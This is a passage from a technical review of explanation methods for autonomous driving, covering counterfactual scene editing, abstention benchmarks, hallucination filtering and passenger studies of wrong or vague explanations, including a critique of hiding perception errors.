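A single monitor checks the percept, while the synthesizer also checks whether a proposed action fits what the subsystems have detected. Gilpin intends the monitors as quick checks that do not interfere with the underlying system, and checking a label against a few rules should be much faster than generating a caption. When a monitor fires, the driver needs a short message such as "Object ahead, type unclear, slowing," and the original label and the rule it broke should go in the log.

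### Editing a scene until the decision changes

A common-sense check can reject an odd percept, but it can't show how the percept affected the system's decision. In *OCTET*, Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) test for such effects by altering a street scene until a driving classifier changes its decision. The classifier predicts from an image whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right, but it does not drive the car.

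OCTET first encodes the image as 40 "blobs", each with a position, size, shape and appearance. Many of them correspond to objects, such as a car on the right. It adjusts the blobs until an image generator reproduces the scene closely and the classifier responds to the copy much as it did to the original. Then it searches for new blobs *z* that minimise

*L*(*M*(*G*(*z*)), *y*) + λ*D*(*z*, *z*₀)

where *G* is the generator, *M* is the classifier, *y* is the opposite decision and *z*₀ is the original set of blobs. The first term falls as the classifier moves towards the opposite decision. The second adds up the changes to every blob, in a way that favours changing a few objects and leaving the rest alone.

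In one example, OCTET changed a classifier's decision about whether the car could go left by moving the cars parked on the left closer. With edits restricted to one yellow car, moving it to the left was enough to change the decision. With edits restricted to the road, a double line was enough. A heat map could have highlighted the yellow car but would not have shown that its position mattered.

Zemni and colleagues also tested whether such images help people understand a classifier. Volunteers familiar with deep learning studied 16 images with the classifier's decisions, and one group also saw OCTET's edited versions. Both groups then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new images. The researchers balanced the images so that half of the decisions were wrong, so a volunteer who simply judged the road correctly would score about 50 per cent. Few studies of driving explanations include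 so many errors.

*Explaining vision-based driving models*, a talk by one of the researchers (Zablocki, 2025), reports results for 20 people in each group. Those who had studied the edited images predicted 70 per cent of the decisions correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the others. Cars on the left side of the road, as well as the right, influenced the classifier's decision about turning right, a flaw the participants did not know about. When asked about its behaviour, 65 per cent of the group with edited images mentioned this flaw, and nobody in the other group did.

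The second result is too large to be chance, even with groups this small. But the study compared edited scenes only with no explanation, so it does not show that they work better than other explanations. Untrained people also might not benefit. *ACTER* (2024) found that counterfactual explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures in a simulated highway task, although its explanations changed the car's earlier actions rather than the scene.

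OCTET is much better suited to testing before deployment than to explaining decisions during a drive. It takes about 28 seconds per edited image, processed in batches of 16, and a car at 35 mph covers about 440 metres in that time. A passenger would also have to work out what had changed in a picture of a street that does not exist. Engineers have time to compare dozens of scenes, which is how they find general tendencies such as the right-turn flaw, and they can then retrain the classifier.

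Reconstructed images also need checking, because reconstruction alone can change the classifier's decision. This happened with about 9 per cent of OCTET's reconstructions, and in those cases the difference between the original and the final edited image may mislead. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* describes a newer method designed to keep the rest of the image intact when it edits an object.

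Zablocki's talk introduces a successor, GIFT, that tests written reasons in a similar way. A vision-language model lists the differences between original and edited images, and a language model uses the lists to propose general reasons. For refusing a right turn, these included dense traffic in the left lane, a wet road and a bright dashboard. Software then adds or removes each feature in other images and measures how often the decision changes. A bright dashboard may appear in many of the edited images by accident, and this test can rule it out as a reason before an engineer acts on it.

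Both methods check the link from the image to the decision. In a modular car, they cannot distinguish a perception error from a planning error, whereas editing the stored object list can. A useful report to the engineer would be "The right-turn decision changes when cars on the left are removed."

### Recognising that the evidence is insufficient

Sometimes a system should say that its cameras do not show enough to explain a scene. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether models can detect such cases. Their benchmark, DriveAnswer, contains 20,151 questions based on nuScenes, each in two versions. The strong version includes all the camera views and moments needed for an answer. The weak version keeps the question and scene but leaves out something essential, so the correct response is to abstain.

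The object in question often stays visible. For example, a single image can clearly show a van but not whether it is moving, since detecting motion takes images from several moments. This makes the test subtler than DriveBench's test with black images, which show nothing.

A model succeeds on a pair if it answers the strong version correctly and abstains on the weak one. Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models to mark the evidence in the images, and counted a marked region as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference region. The table gives percentages for 2,830 pairs from scenes excluded from training.

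| | Strong version correct | Weak version: abstained | Both | Both, with all evidence located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3 | 69.5 | 44.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8 | 49.3 | 17.4 | 7.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4 | 44.1 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6 | 41.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5 | 29.3 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, after training | 82.9 | 99.4 | 82.4 | 63.3 |
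| Qwen3-VL-8B, after training | 83.4 | 98.2 | 82.1 | 62.8 |

Without special training, the models often answered when they should have abstained. They failed most clearly on questions about motion. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83 per cent of the strong versions correctly but succeeded on only 1 per cent of the pairs, so it must have answered at least 82 per cent of the weak versions instead of abstaining. It located all the relevant evidence for about half of these questions, so finding the van in the image evidently did not help it recognise that one image was not enough to judge motion.

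Training on both versions of each question fixed most of this. For Gemma, that step alone raised success on pairs from 44.4 to 81.2 per cent. Its accuracy on the strong versions also rose, so it had not simply learned to abstain more. Training the models to mark the evidence helped them locate it better but made little difference to when they abstained.

The near-perfect abstention after training doesn't show that a model would abstain when glare, fog or darkness hides a pedestrian. Nguyen and colleagues removed views and moments but used only undamaged images. A model may learn to recognise a missing view without learning to judge whether an available view is good enough.

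An explainer that can abstain checks its text against the images available to it. This adds little delay because abstaining is one of the responses the model can give. The message should name what is missing, as in "One image is not enough to tell whether the van is moving", since a passenger could take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

An explainer could also be more cautious when explaining certain manoeuvres. Yu and colleagues found that 61 of 75 Alpamayo reasoning traces about staying in lane were reliable, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes. A carmaker would need figures from everyday driving before deciding which reasons to withhold.

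### Choosing the description that other models support

Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, try to remove invented details by comparing several descriptions of the same scene. Three small vision-language models each describe the image, and another network converts every caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embeddings form the rows of a matrix *M*, which a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits into two parts:

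*M* = *R* + *E*

*R* contains the main patterns that the captions share, and *E* contains what is left over. The method keeps just enough patterns in *R* to account for 95 per cent of the variation in *M*. A caption's score is the length of its row in *E*. The method selects the caption with the lowest score, without using the image at this stage.

The researchers tested the method on 300 nuScenes images, which they shrank to cause more mistakes. GPT-4o used the dataset's annotations to mark invented details, and people checked its work.

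| | Selected captions without invented details (%) | Time per scene (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One caption from one model | 71 to 80 | Not given |
| Several captions from one model | 73 to 81 | Not given |
| Three models revising after reading each other's captions | 79 to 82 | 1.72 to 2.56 |
| Low-rank selection from three models | 87 | 0.84 |

The method improves on the best single model by seven percentage points, but about one in eight of the captions it selects still contains an invented detail. The models were small and the researchers set them to produce varied text, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current systems would perform. The method takes 0.84 seconds, which is fast enough for routine commentary but slow in an emergency, because a car at 35 mph travels 13 metres in that time.

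Long and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when all the models describe the same nonexistent object. Models trained on similar images are likely to share some errors, particularly a tendency to describe what streets usually contain. The method can also penalise the one model that is right. If nine captions describe an empty road at night and the tenth correctly mentions a person with a bicycle, the tenth will tend to have the highest score.

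Under the 95 per cent rule, a low score does not always mean agreement, because a very unusual caption can also score low. Suppose nine captions are identical and the tenth has nothing in common with them, so that its embedding is at right angles to theirs and has the same length. The shared pattern accounts for only 90 per cent of the variation, so the method keeps a second pattern, which is the tenth caption itself. All ten then score zero. Captions of the same street rarely differ this much.

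Low-rank selection checks text against other text. It always selects a caption, even when all the scores are high. A safer version would set a maximum score and output "The camera descriptions disagree" when every caption exceeded it, along with any hazard that at least one caption mentioned.

### When a filter removes the true reason

Checks that make descriptions more accurate can make explanations less faithful. Suppose the car that labelled a post "pedestrian" brakes for it. An explainer with access to the percept produces the sentence "Braking for a pedestrian," which is faithful to the car's reason for braking but inaccurate about the scene.

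A reasonableness monitor would pass the explanation about the pedestrian, since the label and the size fit. Yu and colleagues' monitor, which compares a model's written reasons with its planned path, would also pass it, because the car is braking as the text describes. But if the explanation were pooled with captions from models that recognised the post, low-rank selection would probably discard it as a hallucination and choose something like "Clear road with a post at the kerb." A model trained to abstain might respond that no pedestrian is visible in the images. Both outputs would describe the street better, but neither would tell a passenger why the car had braked.

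The remedy, as with a robot's second detector, is to keep the results of these checks separate from the record of what the car perceived. The display could then show "Braking: pedestrian detected, not confirmed by second camera check." The passenger would see the actual cause and a reason to doubt it, and an engineer would know which part of the car to examine.

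## How passengers respond to wrong explanations and to exposed errors

A display that reads "Braking: pedestrian detected, not confirmed by second camera check" gives passengers a reason to doubt the car. Whether a company would want to install it depends partly on how passengers would react. Three studies have asked people how they feel about explanations that are sometimes wrong. None included a perception error that changed how the car drove, so they measured reactions to wrong explanations while the car drove competently.

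### Identical driving with different explanations

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people in the United States, whose average age was 23.6, short videos of a simulated self-driving car dealing with hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, a flat tyre or another driver cutting in. Each participant watched nine scenes three times. The driving in each scene stayed the same, and only the explanation, given as both dashboard text and speech, changed.

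After each video, participants used scales from 0 to 10 to rate their comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving ability. They also chose whether to rely on the car or take control.

| Error level | Example, as the car brakes for a pedestrian | Comfort | Chose to rely on the car (%) | Satisfaction | Confidence in driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
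| Accurate | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | 4.59 | 36.5 | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Low: wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 3.48 | 24.3 | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| High: wrong action and wrong reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 2.71 | 16.0 | 2.20 | 2.84 |

All differences between levels were significant (*p* < 0.001). A wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by about 1.5 points, and adding a wrong action lowered it by a further 0.8. The researchers had not expected this confidence to fall, because the driving never changed.

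These effects may be larger than they would be on the road. Participants watched the same scene three times and could easily spot the odd explanation, but a passenger has no accurate version to compare it with. Participants were also only imagining a ride. Their general trust in self-driving cars did not change significantly over the session, but by the end they agreed less that they understood why such cars make their decisions.

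Kaufman and colleagues then looked at what would have happened if the car had done what a high-level error described. "Merging right" might mean a missed turning in one scene and a crash in another. When the described action would have caused a crash, satisfaction was 0.46 points lower and confidence 0.45 points lower. Comfort was 0.38 points lower, but this was not significant (*p* = 0.07), though the paper's discussion describes people as far less comfortable in these cases. The choice to rely on the car did not differ reliably. Participants seem to have given some weight to an error's consequences, but much less than to the error itself.

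Participants also rated how harmful and how difficult each driving situation was. For each additional point of average harm, comfort was 0.43 lower, confidence was 0.22 lower, and the share of people who chose to rely on the car was about 7 percentage points lower. For each additional point of difficulty, that share was about 6 percentage points higher. Kaufman and colleagues suggest this was because people doubted they could do better themselves.

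The effect of a wrong reason also depended on the scene. The loss of comfort shrank by 0.43 points for each point of harm and grew by 0.26 for each point of difficulty. The loss of confidence shrank by 0.27 for each point of harm. When the action was also wrong, neither harm nor difficulty significantly changed the loss of comfort, reliance or confidence. Dangerous scenes may already have lowered comfort so much that a wrong reason had less room to lower it further. But these results are hard to interpret, because the analysis covered only 24 scenes and the harmful ones also tended to be the difficult ones (*r* = 0.69).

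### Vague and specific explanations in a simulator

In the experiment in *A Transparency Paradox?*, 39 people wore virtual-reality headsets in a driving simulator. Each took three automated drives of four to five and a half minutes through a town. They heard spoken explanations and could not take control.

The software produced each explanation in several steps:

1. A decision-tree model received a description of the car's surroundings from the CARLA simulator and predicted what the car would do.
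2. If the prediction matched the car's real action, the software traced the branches that had led to it and scored how much each feature, such as the colour of a light, had contributed.
3. It put the highest-scoring features into a template, as in "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane."
4. If the prediction was wrong, fixed rules produced the sentence from the simulator's own record of the scene.

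The explainer therefore worked from a correct description of the road. The researchers then edited its sentences to add perception errors, using published figures on which objects and lights classifiers tend to confuse. When a passenger heard that the car was stopping for a cyclist who was really a pedestrian, no perception system had made that mistake, and the car would have stopped anyway. The study can show how people react to such a sentence, but not whether a real explainer would expose the error.

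For the vague drive, the researchers replaced specific words with general ones, so every traffic light became a "traffic sign", pedestrians became "road users", and anything else that moved became a "vehicle". The other two drives used specific wording, and one exposed a single error while the other exposed twelve. Passengers rated safety, anxiety and the wish to take over on seven-point scales, and pressed a button whenever an explanation or a driving decision made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

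| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 explanations wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 explanations wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A red light is a "traffic sign" | A car is a "van" | A green light is "switched off" |
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |
| Passengers who commented that explanations were implausible | 5 | 3 | 25 |

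Exposing twelve errors instead of one made passengers feel less safe (*p* = 0.017) and more anxious (*p* = 0.01). They were also more anxious on the twelve-error drive than on the vague drive (*p* = 0.003). They rated the vague drive a point higher for safety, but that difference was not significant.

The evidence on passengers' wish to take over is weaker. The number of exposed errors made no significant difference to it. The paper reports a significant difference between the vague and twelve-error drives, with a *p*-value of 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons. However, a standard calculation from the published rankings gives 0.017 before correction and about 0.05 after it, so the result is borderline.

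Each drive also had its own route. The researchers varied the order of the drives, but the twelve errors always occurred on the same route, so that route could have contributed to the anxiety. The vague drive was the longest and gave passengers more time to press the button, so rates are a fairer comparison than totals. Passengers pressed the button about 0.4 times a minute on both the vague and one-error drives, and 1.1 times a minute on the twelve-error drive.

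Vague wording also caused problems. Six passengers found the explanations unintelligible, and one asked to hear whether the light was red or green. Vague wording can't hide every error either. Under the researchers' rules, if the car mislabelled a pedestrian as a "cyclist", the explanation would call the pedestrian a "vehicle", and a passenger who could see the pedestrian would notice the error.

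Vague wording can mislead passengers about how well a car perceives its surroundings. One passenger wrote of the vague drive that, with general terms such as "vehicle" instead of "van", "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", even though those terms gave less evidence of what the car perceived.

On the twelve-error drive, another passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking that the car was making the right decisions. The eye-tracking data may reflect the same reaction. The researchers measured the distance between each passenger's gaze and that of a researcher who had watched the lane ahead and the objects that mattered to the car. The average distance was 3.20 on the twelve-error drive, 4.37 on the vague drive and 7.66 on the one-error drive. These figures come from the paper's table, but its discussion gives the opposite ordering for the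 twelve-error drive. The drives also followed different routes, which could explain the gap. If the table is right, exposed errors may have kept people watching the road.

### How the summary changed

The August 2024 preprint of *A Transparency Paradox?* and the February 2025 journal version report the same ratings but summarise them differently. According to the preprint's abstract, vague explanations that hid errors made participants feel less safe. The ratings behind this claim were 4.89 and 4.93 on a seven-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant in the preprint's own test.

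The journal abstract corrects this, reporting that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer than specific ones with few errors. The claim that passengers prefer specific explanations when perception is good no longer appears in the abstract, but it is still in the discussion section. The questionnaire covered how passengers felt after each drive, not which kind of explanation they preferred.

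Even the corrected summary needs careful reading, because it compares the vague drive with the drive that had only one error. A company with a poor perception system would be more interested in the comparison with the twelve-error drive, which linked vague wording to much lower anxiety. The finding that vagueness brings no benefit applies to cars whose explanations are nearly always right, which have the least reason to be vague.

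### Asking people about wrong answers

For *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev and colleagues gave an online questionnaire to 20 students and industry employees aged 20 to 47. Participants first judged LLaVA's answers, described earlier, to ordinary and misleading questions about five driving scenes. The questionnaire stated what the car was really doing. Participants marked the answers to the misleading questions as wrong in 97 of 100 judgments and were unsure in the other three.

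They then answered general questions about explanations. When asked to choose between hearing an explanation before or after a manoeuvre, they all chose before. None of them had experienced either, so the answers don't show how much warning people want or whether they would still want it on every trip.

Seventeen participants said that incorrect answers would affect their feeling of safety, and the researchers counted 14 as less comfortable if they regularly received wrong answers. To test whether more than 60 per cent of people in general would react in these ways, they calculated

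*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

where *p̂* is the share in the sample, *p*₀ is 0.6 and *n* is 20. A result above 1.645 counted as significant. Safety scored 2.28 and passed, while comfort scored 0.91 and failed.

The test's weakness is its 60 per cent benchmark, which has no connection with how many people would feel unsafe or uncomfortable. The researchers took it from the first part of the same study, where the least convincing answers to ordinary questions had satisfied 60 per cent of the participants. With a benchmark of 50 per cent, an ordinary majority, the same formula gives 1.79 for comfort, which passes. The apparent contrast between safety and comfort therefore depends on the benchmark, and in the sample it is a difference of three people.

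The wording of the questions adds further doubt. Participants could say that wrong answers would affect their feeling of safety, but not whether they would feel more or less safe. The question about comfort also asked whether they would stop using the car. The wrong answers they had just read were LLaVA's replies to misleading questions, so they saw no example of a car misperceiving the road.

### Wrong about the road or wrong about the car

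Kaufman and colleagues use the example of an explanation that calls a pedestrian a cyclist, as does the simulator study. Kaufman and colleagues treat this as an explanation error, in which the car miscommunicates, whereas in the simulator study it is a perception error that the explanation reveals. The wording is the same in both cases, and people in both studies gave lower ratings when they heard such mistakes.

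The two descriptions correspond to different faults, and a passenger would need to know which one had occurred to respond sensibly.

| What the passenger hears as the car brakes for a pedestrian | What happened inside the car | Faithful? | What deserves less trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | The perception system labelled her "cyclist", and the planner braked for a cyclist | Yes | Perception |
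| "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | The percept was correct, but the explanation component used the wrong word | No | The explanations |
| "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | The planner had chosen to merge because of the wrong label, then changed the plan | No longer | Perception and the timing of explanations |
| "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | The car never planned to merge, and the percept was correct | No | The explanations |

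The participants couldn't see the middle column. They heard a wrong word and watched the car brake, which fits both a faithful report of a misclassification and an invented reason. The studies therefore can't show that people would penalise the faithful report as heavily as the invented reason if they could tell them apart. Passengers in real cars usually can't tell them apart either, so the practical effect is likely to be similar.

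Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system, to reassure riders that the car can still drive well when an explanation is wrong. This would help if the explanation system had used the wrong word, but the reassurance would be false if the perception system had mislabelled a pedestrian. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that separate indicators could mislead people when the two systems are connected.

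### The commercial reason to hide errors

Suppose a company's car drives well but sometimes labels pedestrians as cyclists, and its display faithfully reports those labels. If real customers reacted as the participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study did, replacing "cyclist" with "pedestrian" in those explanations would raise the share willing to rely on the car from 24 to 37 per cent. The company could do this by adding a separate system that generates explanations from its own view of the road, without improving the car's perception system.

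Vague wording would cost even less, because the company would only have to change the templates. It could also remove the explanations. Kaufman and colleagues advise that explanation systems "should be deployed with confidence in their accuracy or potentially not at all". That is sound advice about explanations that misreport the car, but a company that checked accuracy against video of the road would also remove faithful reports of perception errors. Neither their study nor the simulator study included a drive without explanations, so neither shows whether passengers would prefer no explanation to one that exposes an error.

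These studies establish a motive but did not examine what companies do. Companies also have a commercial reason to record errors, because engineers need the records to improve the perception system. *A Transparency Paradox?* makes this point about explanation logs and proposes adapting explanations to what different groups need. A company could follow that proposal by giving its engineers every label and its passengers only "vehicle ahead".

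There is a reasonable case for vague explanations. A passenger in a driverless car can't correct a label, and hearing a car ahead described as a van doesn't help if the journey is the same either way. The anxiety some passengers felt on the twelve-error drive is another reason to be vague. However, passengers still make decisions that depend on how well the car perceives the road, such as whether to keep watching, ask for a stop, use the service again, or put a child in the car. If explanations were vague, passengers would have to make those decisions without evidence that is available to the company.

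The listener may also be responsible for the car. A safety driver who hears "vehicle ahead" for a mislabelled cyclist isn't warned that the planner may predict the wrong movement. Sparing the driver anxiety is a poor reason to withhold that warning.

### When lower trust is the right response

*A Transparency Paradox?* refers to calibrated trust, or trust that matches what a system can do. By that standard, perceived safety at least changed in the right direction when it fell on the twelve-error drive. A car that misdescribes half of what it reports deserves less trust than one that makes a single mistake in 22 explanations, and passengers who heard specific explanations could tell those cars apart. Most vague explanations would have been the same in both cars, so passengers would have had little reason to trust one more than the other.

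Passengers had reason to mark the car down even though it obeyed every rule and avoided every collision. It did so because the researchers had arranged for the errors to have no effect, which passengers did not know. In a real car, if the perception system registered a green light as switched off, the planner could treat the junction as having no working signal. One passenger wanted more control at traffic lights for roughly this reason, since a person could tell whether a light was working.

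The fall in confidence that surprised Kaufman and colleagues can also be reasonable. A clip shows one successful manoeuvre, but a wrong label may indicate how the car will perform in the next scene. Someone who takes "cyclist" as evidence of poor perception has reason to be less confident in the car's driving generally. If only the explanation component was at fault, however, they will mistakenly lose confidence in a car that perceives the road correctly.

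Lower trust also has risks. Kaufman and colleagues warn that in cars that sometimes hand control to a person, someone who has lost trust because of a wrong explanation may take over at a bad moment. The studies don't show how far trust should fall, because they did not measure how dangerous the errors would be in a real car. Labelling a van as a car probably matters little, but labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist matters more if the planner then predicts that she will move faster than she does.

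A display could show both the uncertainty and its effect on braking, as in "Pedestrian or cyclist ahead, stopping for either," so that passengers don't have to guess whether the perception problem affects the braking. To support such a message, the car would have to run the planner with each label and find that it stops both times.

### Measuring whether passengers were misled

A comfort rating measures how someone feels about an explanation, and people who have been misled may feel very comfortable. Suppose a car's driving system fails to detect a woman on the crossing ahead. A faithful display reads "Road clear, keeping speed", which alarms a passenger who can see her. A display connected to a second camera reads "Slowing for a pedestrian", although the driving system does not plan to slow. The passenger relaxes and would probably rate this second display higher, even though it hid the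 danger.

The errors in all three studies were also easy to notice. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work by Cabitza and colleagues, who found that non-experts tend to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. Passengers who miss an error on the road would not lower their ratings, so a high average could mean either that the explanations were good or that nobody noticed the bad ones.

Button presses are closer to behaviour, but the simulator study used one button for confusion, anxiety and feeling unsafe. On the twelve-error drive, passengers pressed it 4.9 times on average. Even if each press responded to a different wrong explanation, more than half of the wrong explanations drew no press. Passengers may have missed those errors, or noticed them and judged them harmless.

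Other measures have right and wrong answers:

- **Beliefs about the percept.** Researchers pause the drive and ask, "Has the car detected the woman on the crossing?" They compare the answer with the car's log. A passenger who answers yes when she is missing from the percept has been misled.
- **Prediction.** Passengers say what the car will do next, before it does it. The CW-Net and OCTET user tests asked for predictions of this kind, about a car and a driving classifier respectively.
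- **Diagnosis.** After a mistake, passengers or engineers choose between a perception error, a planning error and a faulty explanation.
- **Intervention.** People who can brake or request a stop do so when they think it necessary, and researchers record whether they acted in time.

Interventions need a comparison with drives on which nothing is wrong, because a nervous passenger who stops every car will catch every fault. Signal detection theory, a standard method for separating sensitivity from caution, offers a suitable score:

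*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of faulty drives that passengers stop, *F* is the share of sound drives that they stop, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. If passengers stop 50 per cent of faulty drives and 10 per cent of sound ones, *d′* is 1.28. Suppose a new display makes them anxious, and they stop 90 per cent of faulty drives and 50 per cent of sound ones. *d′* is still 1.28, because they have become more cautious but no better at telling the drives apart. If they stop 90 per cent of faulty drives but still only 10 per cent of sound ones, *d′* rises to 2.56, and the display has given them useful information.

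An experiment with these measures would have to vary the accuracy of the car's perception and the type of explanation separately. Perception would be correct on some drives and wrong on others, including some where the error makes the car drive dangerously, which a simulator can test safely. On each kind of drive, one group would hear what the planner acted on, another a plausible description of the road, a third a vague explanation, and a fourth nothing. If the people who heard the plausible description reported the most comfort but stopped the fewest dangerous drives, their comfort would be evidence against that kind of explanation.
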